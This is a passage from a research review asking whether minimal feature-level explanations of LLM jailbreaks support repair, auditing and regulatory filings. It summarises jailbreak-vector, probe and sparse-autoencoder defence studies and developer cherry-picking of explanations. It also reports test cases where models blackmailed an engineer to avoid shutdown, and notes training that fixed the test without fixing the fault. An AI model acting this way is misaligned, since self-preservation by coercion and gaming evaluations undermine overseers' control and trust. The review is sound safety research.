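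Yavuz's method would apply fairly directly to jailbreaks. An analyst could choose 12 candidate patches at one layer for one jailbreak, run all 4,096 combinations, and list the subset-minimal sets that restore refusal. At the average speed of Kumar and Ahuja's search, about a third of a second per patch, the runs would take less than half an hour. Half the candidates could come from LOCA's list and half from patches that scored well at the first step but that LOCA never selected, since the list alone may leave out patches that could replace the ones on it.

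## Whether a minimal explanation shows what to repair

Once an engineer has a short list of patches that bring a refusal back, the obvious next step is to make the change permanent. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Changing these features restores refusal on this prompt.
2. The same change restores refusal on related prompts.
3. The change leaves harmless behaviour intact.
4. Therefore, these features are what to fix.

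A method like LOCA provides evidence only for the first claim. The next two are about the repair, and an engineer could test them for any change to the model, regardless of where the idea came from. If both are true, the repair works, but that doesn't show that these features caused the failure or that changing them is the best repair available.

### Refusal on the original prompt

A restored refusal can be weak evidence that a change has repaired the fault. In a control experiment for *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) subtracted a random vector from the activations of four chat models during jailbreaks that had succeeded. On average, only 57% to 71% of the jailbreaks still worked, depending on the model, so a change with no connection to safety stopped the rest. Some of the new answers weren't refusals, because the vector had made the model drift away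 from the question.

LOCA's test is stricter in this respect, because a garbled answer is unlikely to start with the same token as the original refusal. Even so, a restored refusal is better evidence if random changes of the same size don't produce one.

### Ways to restore refusal and ways to lose it

Multiple explanations can help or hurt a repair, depending on what there are several of. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request when feature X is active and at least one of Y and Z is active too. A jailbreak can then succeed in two minimal ways:

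| The jailbreak suppresses | Smallest ways to restore refusal |
|---|---|
| Y and Z | {Y} or {Z} |
| X | {X} |

If a jailbreak suppresses both Y and Z, and keeping either one active would have prevented the failure, then {Y} and {Z} are equally small explanations. Knowing both gives an engineer a choice of repairs. If holding Z active makes the model write worse code and holding Y active does not, the engineer can choose Y. An analyst who reported only {Z} would have hidden the better repair.

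When a model can lose refusal in several ways, blocking one can leave the others open. With Y held active, an attacker can still suppress X. Neither explanation of the first jailbreak mentions X, because X was active throughout, so even a complete list of explanations for that jailbreak would not reveal this weakness. A unique explanation is no safer as a guide to repair. A jailbreak that suppresses only X has exactly one minimal explanation, but holding X active does not block the route through Y and Z.

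To close both routes, the engineer has to protect X and either Y or Z. This is the hitting-set problem again. If there are ten routes and no two share a feature, the repair has to involve at least ten features, however short each explanation is.

If the engineer holds X and Y active on every prompt, the model refuses everything. The repair should apply only to harmful requests, so it needs a way to recognise them that the next jailbreak can't also defeat.

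### Whether a repair for one jailbreak stops others

How many routes real jailbreaks use is an empirical question, and two studies seem to give opposite answers.

Ball and colleagues computed a *jailbreak vector* for each of about a dozen types of jailbreak. They measured a middle layer's activations at the last token of 282 harmful requests, with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the differences. They then subtracted each vector at every token while the model processed other prompts. Their test set had 20 successful jailbreaks of each type, so the success rate without intervention was 100%.

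| Model | Success rate with the least effective jailbreak vector | Success rate with a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 13.1% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 13.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.8% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 10.7% | 71.4% |

These figures are averages over all the types, including the one that supplied the vector. Even vectors from jailbreaks that append a meaningless string of characters worked against jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

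The repair works much less well than average for some pairs of jailbreak types. An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), gives the results for each pair on MPT. The vector from a jailbreak that asks for a Wikipedia article left only 9% of jailbreaks working on average, but it left 11 of the 20 that dictate a style for the answer working. An attacker who knew about the repair would use one of those.

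Much of the transfer seems to depend on a shared harmfulness signal. When Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors, the average success rate rose from 2% to 48% on Vicuna 13B, from 2% to 40% on Vicuna 7B, and from almost zero to 30% on Qwen. On MPT it rose only from 4.5% to 6.6%, so that model's jailbreaks must have something else in common.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They appear to have built the collection of 10,800 jailbreak attempts that Kumar and Ahuja later used. They trained *probes* on five models. These are small classifiers that read the activations at the last token of the prompt and predict whether the jailbreak will succeed. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two, provided their training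 data included examples of every attack method.

Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and trained probes on nine at a time. On the attack left out of training, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes transferred well only on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features, and they list Ball and colleagues' work among the studies they dispute.

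The two sets of results are compatible because one study tested whether a change stops jailbreaks and the other tested whether a measurement predicts which ones succeed. For example, strengthening the harmfulness signal might defeat three attacks that disguise the same request in different ways, even if the strength of that signal doesn't show which of them would have worked. Similarly, Ball and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks generally weakened the harmfulness signal, but the types that weakened it most were not the most successful.

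The studies have one model in common, Llama 3.2 3B. On that model, 9% to 18% of jailbreaks still worked with Ball and colleagues' vectors, compared with 57% with a random vector, but the researchers could test only three types of jailbreak. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

The experiment that changes the model's behaviour is more relevant to repair, and it gives reasonable evidence that one change can stop many kinds of jailbreak. But the change that transferred was much broader than a minimal explanation. A jailbreak vector averages over hundreds of prompts and shifts the activations at every token, while LOCA's patches copy particular values to a few tokens of one prompt. The closest evidence on narrow changes is less encouraging, since each of Yavuz's groups of neurons had little effect on questions other than the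 one it came from. A direct test would be to take the features from one LOCA explanation, change them during jailbreaks of other types, and count how many refusals return.

### What feature-based defences cost

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* tests a defence, CC-Delta, that is closer to repair by explanation because it changes selected features. It looks at the tokens of a harmful request with and without a jailbreak template around them, and uses a statistical test to find the features that the template consistently strengthens or weakens. It then shifts the top-ranked features back while the model runs:

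$$\tilde h=h+\alpha\,W_{\text{dec}}(m\odot\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ contains each feature's average shift, $m$ is 1 for the selected features and 0 for the rest, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The second term is the same at every token, so the list of features reduces to a single steering vector. Two lists with hardly any features in common could produce nearly the same vector, in which case they would be the same repair.

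The researchers chose the features using five template attacks, and the defence also worked against seven types of attack they had held out. It was less effective against PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt up to 20 times in response to the target's answers. CC-Delta raised Llama's safety score under PAIR from 17 to 32 out of 100, with losses of up to 10 points in usefulness.

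The next table shows the trade-off between safety and usefulness on the main set of attacks. Each cell gives the score without the defence, then at the safest setting that loses at most 10 points on any measure of usefulness, then at the safest setting overall.

| Model | Safety | Following instructions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 → 63.3 → 99.6 | 65.7 → 56.4 → 25.5 | 100 → 100 → 19.8 |
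| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 → 70.5 → 98.9 | 81.1 → 71.9 → 24.3 | 100 → 99.9 → 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 74.1 → 99.3 | 84.5 → 77.7 → 29.4 | 99.8 → 95.9 → 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 → 70.4 → 99.2 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 30.0 | 99.8 → 92.0 → 6.1 |

The near-perfect safety scores are misleading because a model that writes nonsense can't give useful instructions for a crime. At the settings an engineer might deploy, safety improved by 7 to 17 points, and the models became noticeably worse at following instructions.

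The choice of harmless behaviour to measure also matters. On 16,072 harmless prompts that look harmful, the models' willingness to answer declined more slowly than their ability to follow instructions, so an engineer who checked only for needless refusals would have missed part of the damage. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) finds more generally that steering can preserve the capabilities an engineer tests while damaging others, such as solving school maths problems.

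Other interventions on refusal have had similar side effects. According to the CC-Delta paper, an earlier defence by O'Brien and colleagues (2024) strengthened features linked to refusal and made the model refuse more attacks, but substantially reduced its general knowledge scores. Ball and colleagues' vectors almost eliminated jailbreaks of Qwen1.5 14B, but this model also lost the most accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropping 16 percentage points. The Vicuna and MPT models lost at most 2.8 points.

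CC-Delta often needed tens to hundreds of features to work well. The researchers suspect that some earlier attempts failed because they changed only a handful. If so, the shortest list of features that restores one refusal is probably too short for a defence. The useful features also made little sense to a reader. On Llama, the third-ranked feature's label is about music artists and the fourth's is about healthy drinks. An engineer who repaired only the features with plausible labels would have left both out.

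It is also unclear how much the features help compared with simpler defences that need no explanation of the failure. Adding a reminder to the prompt that the model should be responsible raised safety by 6 to 11 points with almost no loss of usefulness. On Llama, this reached a safety score of 77.3, higher than CC-Delta's at the 10-point limit. Latent adversarial training, another alternative, trains the model to respond safely even when its activations are disturbed. On Qwen, it reached a safety score of 79.5 with smaller losses than CC-Delta, although it used about twice as much data. On Llama, it ruined the model's fluency. However, an engineer can adjust CC-Delta's strength without retraining.

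### Where a behaviour is and where to edit it

The argument for repair assumes that the place where a patch restores a behaviour is a good place to edit the model. Researchers first tested this on factual knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing to 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For a prompt such as "Paris is located in", they added noise to the word "Paris" so that the model lost the answer, then restored the original activations in a few adjacent layers to see how much of the answer came back. Restoring activations in this way is much like patching a jailbroken model until it refuses.

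They then edited the weights at various layers to make the model state a false answer, and found that the edits did not work best where tracing had located the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. One reason is that the edits were easy. The average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But this is also a problem for the argument, because an edit can work well where tracing finds little sign of the fact.

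In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) extended this to truthfulness, using a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to choose the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a standard steering vector at these heads made the model more truthful, but adding one at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads have a special role in truthfulness.

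The difference disappeared when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each group. Random heads then did about as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. They also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that each matched that result alone. None of the five had stood out in the probes. The chosen heads' original advantage therefore came partly from a poor editing method that happened to suit them.

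More recent evidence is mixed. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) reports that a steering vector against insecure code works better at heads chosen for their causal effect than at heads chosen by probes. But the comparison used only one simple kind of steering vector, as Wang and Veitch's first experiment did, so an optimised edit might reduce the gap.

The most direct test of repair by explanation is in *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026), which studied a small but persistent fault in AI agents. A user asks the agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means, even though only one is addressed to Sam. In five families of models, the researchers found a direction at one layer that controlled whether the agent acted or asked. Changing the activations along that direction at a single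 token made the agent act in 72% to 100% of new cases, while random directions at the same layer had no effect.

These figures come from pushing the activations well beyond their usual values. When Zavattari and colleagues instead set the direction to the average value it has when the agent acts correctly, they fixed 12% to 20% of the failures in four families and 75% in the fifth. So most of the failures would still have happened if this one quantity had been normal, which means that a change can repair a failure without being a good counterfactual explanation of it.

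They then tried to make the repair permanent. They trained two versions of each model on identical data, one only in the layers around the place they had found and the other in all layers. A successful repair had to stop the needless questions while keeping the useful ones and the model's general abilities.

| Model family | Training only the located layers | Training all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Passed every run | Failed every run |
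| Gemma, OLMo | Failed | Passed |
| Mistral Nemo | Failed | Passed all but one run |
| Phi-4 | Varied from run to run | Passed |

The explanation was useful for Qwen, where training all the layers made the agent stop asking many questions it should have asked. For the other models, this broader repair was the better choice. Zavattari and colleagues set a rule in advance to predict which models would benefit from a local repair, but both that rule and a revised version failed. Phi-4 is perhaps the most awkward case, because the lever worked on every failure they tested, yet the local repair was unreliable.

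### Fixing the test instead of the fault

A repair can also work on the original prompt and many similar ones without fixing the wider problem. Anthropic had this difficulty with some models that behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI faced a similar dilemma and behaved well. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training answers included more reasoning about ethics, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

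Despite this apparent success, scores on separate automated audits did not improve. The training left most of the underlying problem in place and made the tests less useful as a warning of it.

Kutasov and colleagues got about the same improvement from a set of conversations totaling 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In these conversations, which looked quite different from the tests, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The resulting model also did better on the audits.

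These experiments changed the training data rather than editing features, so they are only indirect evidence about minimal explanations. Kutasov and colleagues also say that training directly on the failure is sensible for a narrow problem, such as susceptibility to a specific jailbreak. An engineer who only wants to block one known template may therefore need nothing more. But the restored refusal doesn't show whether the jailbreak is a narrow problem or a symptom of a broader one. To find out, the engineer needs tests that look as different from the original jailbreak as the advice conversations did from the blackmail scenarios.

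### What an explanation has to add

An explanation should guide a repair only if it leads to a better repair than an engineer could make without it. A fair test compares repairs that disrupt the same amount of harmless behaviour. One repair uses the explanation's features, another uses a different flipping set or random features, and a third does not use the explanation, such as the reminder in the prompt or training in all layers.

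The engineer should compare the candidate repairs on types of attack that weren't used to choose the features, and report the worst result as well as the average. The tests should also include some capabilities that the engineer didn't use to tune the repair. Someone should then attack the repaired model, because it may still stop refusing in ways that no explanation of the original jailbreak covers.

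Running all these tests on every candidate would take a lot of computation, but trying each one at low strength first may narrow the choice. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, steered small language models on up to 3,000 questions and tried to predict when steering would change the intended answer without damaging related knowledge or general abilities. In the main test, on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the best kind of direction succeeded at one or more strengths in only 12.3% of cases, compared with 8.9% for random directions. On a 2-billion-parameter model tested with 500 of the questions, the best kind succeeded in 31.2% of cases, compared with 7.2%. Measurements of where the model represented the answer added little to the predictions. The best guide was a trial run at low strength, which predicted the effects of stronger steering fairly well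 in all three models used for confirmation, with scores of 0.80 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Jing and colleagues studied factual and reasoning questions, so their result may not apply to refusal. If it does, an engineer with several flipping sets could apply each one weakly to a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, and develop only those that move the model towards refusing the harmful prompts without affecting its responses to the harmless ones.

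## Whether an auditor can rely on a minimal explanation

An engineer who repairs the wrong features can discover the mistake by testing the repair on new attacks, but an auditor who accepts a misleading explanation may never discover it, because the explanation is often the only evidence about why the model failed.

An auditor can rely on a minimal explanation only if it meets two conditions. A second competent analyst who studies the same failure should reach a compatible conclusion, and the party giving the explanation should not be able to choose a convenient one. Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee the other. Two analysts can disagree even if neither has tried to get a particular answer, and a developer that always uses the same method to make itself look good will get the same answer every time.

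### The freedom to choose

When an explanation names only a few attributes, somebody has to choose which ones. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that this choice gives lenders a new kind of power over applicants. For example, a lender that tells a refused applicant how to qualify must decide which loan the advice is for. It could explain how to qualify for a loan at the interest rate most profitable to the lender, and the applicant might never learn that a cheaper loan was possible.

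The lender also decides how to compare changes in different attributes. If it scales each attribute by how much that attribute varies in the lender's data, it might treat $5,000 of income as equivalent to a year in the same job. A competitor with different data might treat $10,000 as equivalent to that year. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different explanations without either making a mistake.

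*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways a company can steer an explanation without changing the model or the data. It can switch to another type of explanation, change the settings or the software, or, if the search involves chance, rerun it until it produces a convenient explanation. DiCE lets its user list the attributes it may change, so a company that leaves sex off the list will never get an explanation that mentions sex.

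Goethals and colleagues illustrate the problem with one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. The SEDC algorithm changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, DiCE changed only the applicant's other investments, and WIT changed all 14 attributes, including sex. They conclude that a company could get any attribute into the explanation by switching algorithms. That is true here only because of WIT, whose explanation isn't minimal, since it includes the change to the bank account, which is enough on its own to reverse the refusal. If an auditor accepted only minimal explanations, the company could no longer do this, but it could still choose between the bank account and the investments.

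A developer explaining a jailbreak can similarly choose which explanation to report. Kumar and Ahuja's two explanations of the firearms jailbreak came from layers 3 and 11, and only the one from layer 11 suggests that the model treated the request like a question about code. A developer that found this embarrassing could report the layer 3 explanation instead.

### Choosing the rule after seeing the results

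In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues give a precise definition of the abuse. They start from the *explanation specification*, the full list of choices behind an explanation: the models, the search methods, and the rule for ranking the results, including how to break ties. For a person $x$, the models and methods produce a list of candidate explanations, and the rule puts them in order. A reported explanation $e$ is cherry-picked if

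$$\text{rank}_x(e)>1$$

In other words, the provider reported it even though another candidate ranked higher.

Their example is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000, whom a bank refuses a loan. The bank has five candidate explanations:

| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Attributes changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
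| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

The bank's rule is to report the explanation with the fewest changes, which is candidate 1. But candidate 1 changes her gender, and the bank does not want to disclose that, so it looks for another defensible rule. If it rescales every attribute to run from 0 to 1 and measures ordinary distance, candidate 3 comes first by a small margin. The bank reports candidate 3 and states that it ranks explanations by distance. An auditor who repeats the calculation will find nothing wrong. Hinns and colleagues call this *omittance*, because the bank omits the rule it really used from its disclosure.

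The bank can also influence which candidate is closest by choosing which candidates to include, because it rescales each attribute by the range of values among them. Suppose it added a sixth candidate with an income of €45,000, a permanent job and no other changes. Differences in income would then count for less, and candidate 1 would become the closest, even though neither it nor candidate 3 had changed. An auditor therefore has to know how the provider drew up the list as well as how it ranked the candidates.

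A developer could do the same with patches. As shown earlier, for any subset-minimal flipping set, there are weights that make it the unique minimum. The developer would only need to find weights that an auditor would accept as reasonable.

### What an auditor can detect

How much an auditor can check depends on access, which Hinns and colleagues divide into three levels:

| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can check |
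|---|---|---|
| Full procedural | The stated models, methods, ranking rule, code and seeds | Whether the stated procedure produces the reported explanation and ranks it first |
| Partial procedural | Only some of these, such as the code without the seeds | Whether the explanation is plausible given what is missing |
| Explanation-only | The explanations | Whether they contradict one another or the stated type of model |

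A test of full access used the Adult income data, with a provider that wanted to avoid mentioning sex, relationship or marital status. For each person, the provider ran DiCE with ten different seeds and chose from the ten results. When the provider claimed to report the closest explanation, the auditor could rerun the procedure and find closer ones that the provider had passed over.

The provider did much better when it said it reported the explanation with the fewest changes. In the first ten cases, the auditor found no discrepancy. In eight of the first 100 cases, another candidate changed fewer attributes than the reported one.

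If 8% of cases expose the provider, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 43% chance of finding none of them. The auditor would have to check 36 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. In the other 92%, the reported explanation changed as few attributes as any candidate, so it satisfied the stated rule whatever the provider's real reason for choosing it. Candidates often tie on the number of changes, and the provider can then choose freely among them unless the specification says how to break ties.

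For an auditor with partial access, the average quality of explanations is a poor test for cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues varied the seeds of the model and the search, with and without permission to change the sensitive attributes. Changing the seed often affected the quality of the explanations more than hiding attributes did. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the search that couldn't change sensitive attributes changed fewer attributes on average. DiCE stops at the first explanation that works, and a search with fewer options may reach a short one sooner.

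An auditor can occasionally detect a false statement about a model from its explanations alone. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear model, but tells one rejected applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan and tells another that a lower income would have done so. A linear model with a single weight for income can't produce both explanations. But the auditor would have to collect explanations from several applicants to notice the contradiction, and most banks wouldn't make such an obvious mistake.

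Even with full access, the auditor sees only what the provider discloses. The auditor can rerun the code to confirm that the stated procedure produces the explanation, but not to confirm that the provider tried no other procedures. Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, might be able to check whether it did.

An embedded evaluator who can read the developer's experiment logs could look for searches that the developer ran but didn't report. One who can read the model's activations could run a different search on the same jailbreak. But an evaluator who can see only the model's answers can't check a feature-based explanation. The public may have less access than the evaluator. If a developer redacts the settings behind an explanation, readers of the report see only the explanation and have to rely on the evaluator's judgement.

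### What companies will have to file in Europe

These explanations could also end up in legal documents. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to prepare technical documentation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) identifies the parts that interpretability research might supply. Annex IV of the Act requires a description of "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the system's outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They request these explanations from the organisation that used the system, which may not have built it.

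The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the documentation duty to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of certain regulated products. Annex IV still sets the minimum content, although smaller companies may use a simplified form. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

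The amendment did not change Article 86, and the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 has passed. But Article 86's right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't take effect until December 2027, so the right will probably have little practical force before then.

Neither provision requires a counterfactual explanation or an account of what happens inside a model. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't become a high-risk system merely because someone can jailbreak it. A company might still file an explanation based on a model's internals, and an authority would then have to decide how much weight to give it.

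### Whether two analysts would file the same claim

Mahale tested how far such a filing depends on who prepares it. The test used GPT-2 small and the naming task described earlier, in which the model must work out whom John gave a drink to. An analyst looking for the circuit behind this behaviour must make seven choices, including how to search, how to disable a connection, how to score a circuit and where to set the size threshold. Mahale took every option from published work and ran 15,840 combinations. The threshold rule admitted no circuit in 8,279 of them, which left 7,561.

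A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim of the kind a company might file under Annex IV. The main version states which layers dominate the circuit and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or widely distributed. The *flip rate* is the probability that two different combinations, picked at random, lead to different claims. If $N$ combinations produce a claim and $n_c$ of them produce claim $c$, it is

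$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose six of ten analysts make one claim, three make a second and one makes a third. They form 45 pairs, of which 15 agree on the first claim and 3 on the second. The other 27 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 60%.

Mahale's criterion for filing uses the share of combinations that produce the most common claim, $\pi^*$. The evidence is fit to file at a tolerance of $\alpha$ if

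$$\pi^*\ge 1-\alpha$$

At a tolerance of 20%, for example, at least 80% of the combinations must produce the same claim.

| What Mahale held constant | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The random seed | 73.1% |
| The way of disabling connections | 70.1% |
| The metric for scoring circuits | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, which was also removed from the claim | 27.1% |

The most common claim had a share of only 41.1%, so the evidence failed at every tolerance Mahale chose in advance, from 5% to 20%. Even the simplest claim for an affected person, which had two possible versions, flipped 39.5% of the time.

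The headline figure of 73.2% probably overstates the disagreement. The most common claim was that a widely distributed circuit relies mainly on early layers, and the next most common was that a sparse circuit relies mainly on late layers. Mahale regards these claims as contradictory. They do contradict each other as filings, but both could be accurate because they describe different circuits, one covering a large part of the network and the other a small part.

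Differences in circuit size also affect Mahale's finding that the median pair of circuits shares only 4% of its combined connections. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even if a circuit of 10 connections lay entirely inside one of 10,000, the two would share only 0.1% of their combined connections.

The 27.1% figure is fairer because it compares only circuits of the same size, and only on which layers dominate. But it averages very different cases. In the breakdown by size, where the claim also includes size, circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections always led to the same claim. For circuits of up to 2,000 connections, pairs of the same size disagreed about 45% of the time.

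Agreement among the largest circuits isn't reassuring either, because circuits of the same sizes made from random connections also gave a single claim every time. A company could therefore file a claim based on 10,000 connections and fully meet the criterion without having learned anything about the model. An auditor should ask how often random circuits of the same size would agree.

By that test, the circuits contain some information. At a fixed size, claims based on them flipped 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for claims based on random circuits. This advantage comes from circuits of up to 200 connections. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, claims based on random circuits agreed more often, because a random circuit that large touches most of the network's components and nearly always leads to the same claim.

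The criterion has other gaps that an authority would need to close before using it. It tests only the share of the most common claim, so a company could meet it and still file a minority claim. The company also declares which analytic choices are defensible. Mahale requires a citation for each option, but a company could leave out options that lead to an unwelcome claim, which would be another form of omittance. At the loosest tolerance, where the most common claim has a share of exactly 80%, two analysts will still disagree 32% to 36% of the time, well above the 20% that Mahale set in advance as the threshold for instability.

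### Different claims or different mechanisms

The disagreement would matter less if the circuits all did the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found this on a copying task, and Mahale tested for it by checking whether two circuits got the same prompts right.

On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, but circuits with these accuracies would agree almost as often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't functionally interchangeable, so the filings don't just describe one mechanism in different words.

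This conclusion is too strong for the circuits that matter most. Circuit accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on size. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the least accurate circuits barely perform the task. Their disagreement is a good reason not to file them, but it isn't evidence that the model has several mechanisms. At the other extreme, circuits gave the same result on up to 92% of prompts. Kappa was still low because the circuits rarely failed on the same prompts. This could happen even with a shared mechanism, if disabling the rest of the network disrupted each circuit differently.

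Mahale tested only one small model on one task, and has planned but not yet run a replication on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The experiment also concerns circuits that preserve a behaviour, whereas a jailbreak explanation is a set of changes that flips one. A similar experiment on LOCA could vary the layer, autoencoder, token-matching method and stopping rule, and count how often the plain-language conclusion changed.

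### When one counterfactual is enough

An auditor who only needs to show that something went wrong can rely on much less. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) consider what a person needs to contest an automated decision, which they define as demanding that someone revoke or at least review it. In their example, an employer's model rejects a job applicant named Kenji. It would have accepted him with one more year of experience, the smallest change under the employer's measure, but it would also have accepted him if he had been white.

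Huang and Grote argue that Kenji can base his challenge on the second counterfactual, even though it isn't minimal. The employer's measure of similarity is questionable, and a decision that depends on race can be challenged even if more experience would also have helped. They require that the attribute be one the decision should not depend on, and that the dependence be robust enough to justify a review.

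"Not minimal" here means only that another counterfactual is closer. The single change of race is enough, so it is subset-minimal in the sense used earlier. Counterfactuals with unnecessary changes are much weaker grounds for a challenge. In one explanation of the woman's income in the Adult data, for example, the change of race may have contributed nothing. Before relying on a counterfactual like that, an auditor should undo the other changes and check whether race still makes a difference.

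Conversely, testing attributes one at a time can miss discrimination. Huang and Grote give the case of a woman of colour whom a model rejects. It would still have rejected her if she had been a white woman or a man of colour, but would have accepted her if she had been a white man. To rule out discrimination, an auditor has to test combinations of attributes too. With one alternative value per attribute, three attributes require seven tests and ten require 1,023.

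Suppose a developer blames a jailbreak on features that respond to odd punctuation, and an auditor finds that strengthening one harmfulness feature also makes the model refuse. The developer can't refute this by saying its own explanation is shorter, because both explanations are true of the same run. The auditor has shown that the model would have refused if that feature had been stronger, provided that random changes of the same size don't have the same effect.

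A minimal explanation is better evidence that a feature mattered than that it didn't, as with Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals about race. A single set of features that changes the model's output when altered can't support a developer's claim that some other feature played no part, because another equally minimal set may include that feature.

### Which remedies would help

Hinns and colleagues recommend preventing cherry-picking instead of trying to detect it afterwards, mainly by standardising specifications within each industry. If the bank had committed to counting changes before it saw the five candidates, it could not have switched to measuring distance. For a jailbreak, the specification would have to fix the layer, the autoencoder, the feature labels, the token-matching method, the stopping rule and the tie-breaking rule. It should also limit the search by number of steps,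 because under a time limit, faster hardware could lead to a different explanation.

A developer could still try many specifications in private and commit to the most flattering one. An auditor can make this harder by waiting until the developer has committed before choosing which jailbreaks it has to explain. Partial standardisation isn't enough, since fixing the most influential choice in Mahale's experiment still left a flip rate of 59.4%. Fixing every choice would make two analysts agree, but partly by deciding arbitrarily between equally good explanations. With twelve interchangeable features, they would always report the same one of the 924 smallest flipping sets, and an auditor might mistake that consistency for evidence that the set is special.

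Publishing the random seed helps only if the provider didn't choose it. Suppose 90% of runs produce an explanation that mentions sex. A provider that tries ten independent seeds has a 65% chance of finding at least one that produces an explanation without it, and can then publish that seed. The auditor should choose the seed, or the provider should report results for a list of seeds fixed in advance. The choice of seed matters for a method like DiCE, but fixing the seed made almost no difference in Mahale's experiment. LOCA returns the same patches whenever it runs with the same settings, so for jailbreaks, randomness is more likely to come from training the autoencoder.

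Reporting every minimal set goes further, because nobody has to choose between them. It is also the only remedy here that would let an auditor conclude that a feature played no part. But the list may be very long, and it is complete only for the candidate features the developer chose to include. Barocas and colleagues also warn that giving applicants many explanations may eventually reveal a lender's whole model, which lenders will resist. With jailbreaks, a full list of the features that restore refusal might also show an attacker what to suppress, so a developer could reasonably give it to auditors without publishing it.

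Letting the auditor ask the questions would take less work. Huang and Grote propose that people affected by a decision should be able to test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to look for. They limit the number because too many queries could expose private data or allow someone to copy the model. These risks are smaller with an embedded evaluator, who already works under an agreement with the developer. The evaluator could name features or groups of features and check whether patching them restores refusal. Each check takes one run of the model, and the developer can't prepare a convenient answer without knowing which features the evaluator will pick.

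## Whether a minimal explanation shows what the model represents

An auditor often needs only a modest claim, such as that the model would have refused if one feature had been stronger, but researchers usually want to claim more. Kumar and Ahuja, for example, conclude that a jailbreak led a Llama model to represent a request about firearms as similar to a harmless question about code. This is a claim about what the model's activations mean, and two successful patches are not enough to establish it.

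### Three claims about one feature

Suppose a jailbroken model refuses again after an analyst strengthens a feature labelled "harmful request". The analyst could go on to make a claim of control, use or representation, each stronger than the one before:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Effect of an equally minimal alternative |
|---|---|---|
| *Control*: changing this feature can restore refusal | The patched run, and random changes of the same size that fail | None |
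| *Use*: this feature is part of how the model normally comes to refuse this request | The reverse patch, with values in the normal range | The feature may be one reason among several |
| *Representation*: this feature is how the model represents harm | Tests on many kinds of prompt, on judgements of harm as well as refusals, and against rival features | The claim needs a further argument |

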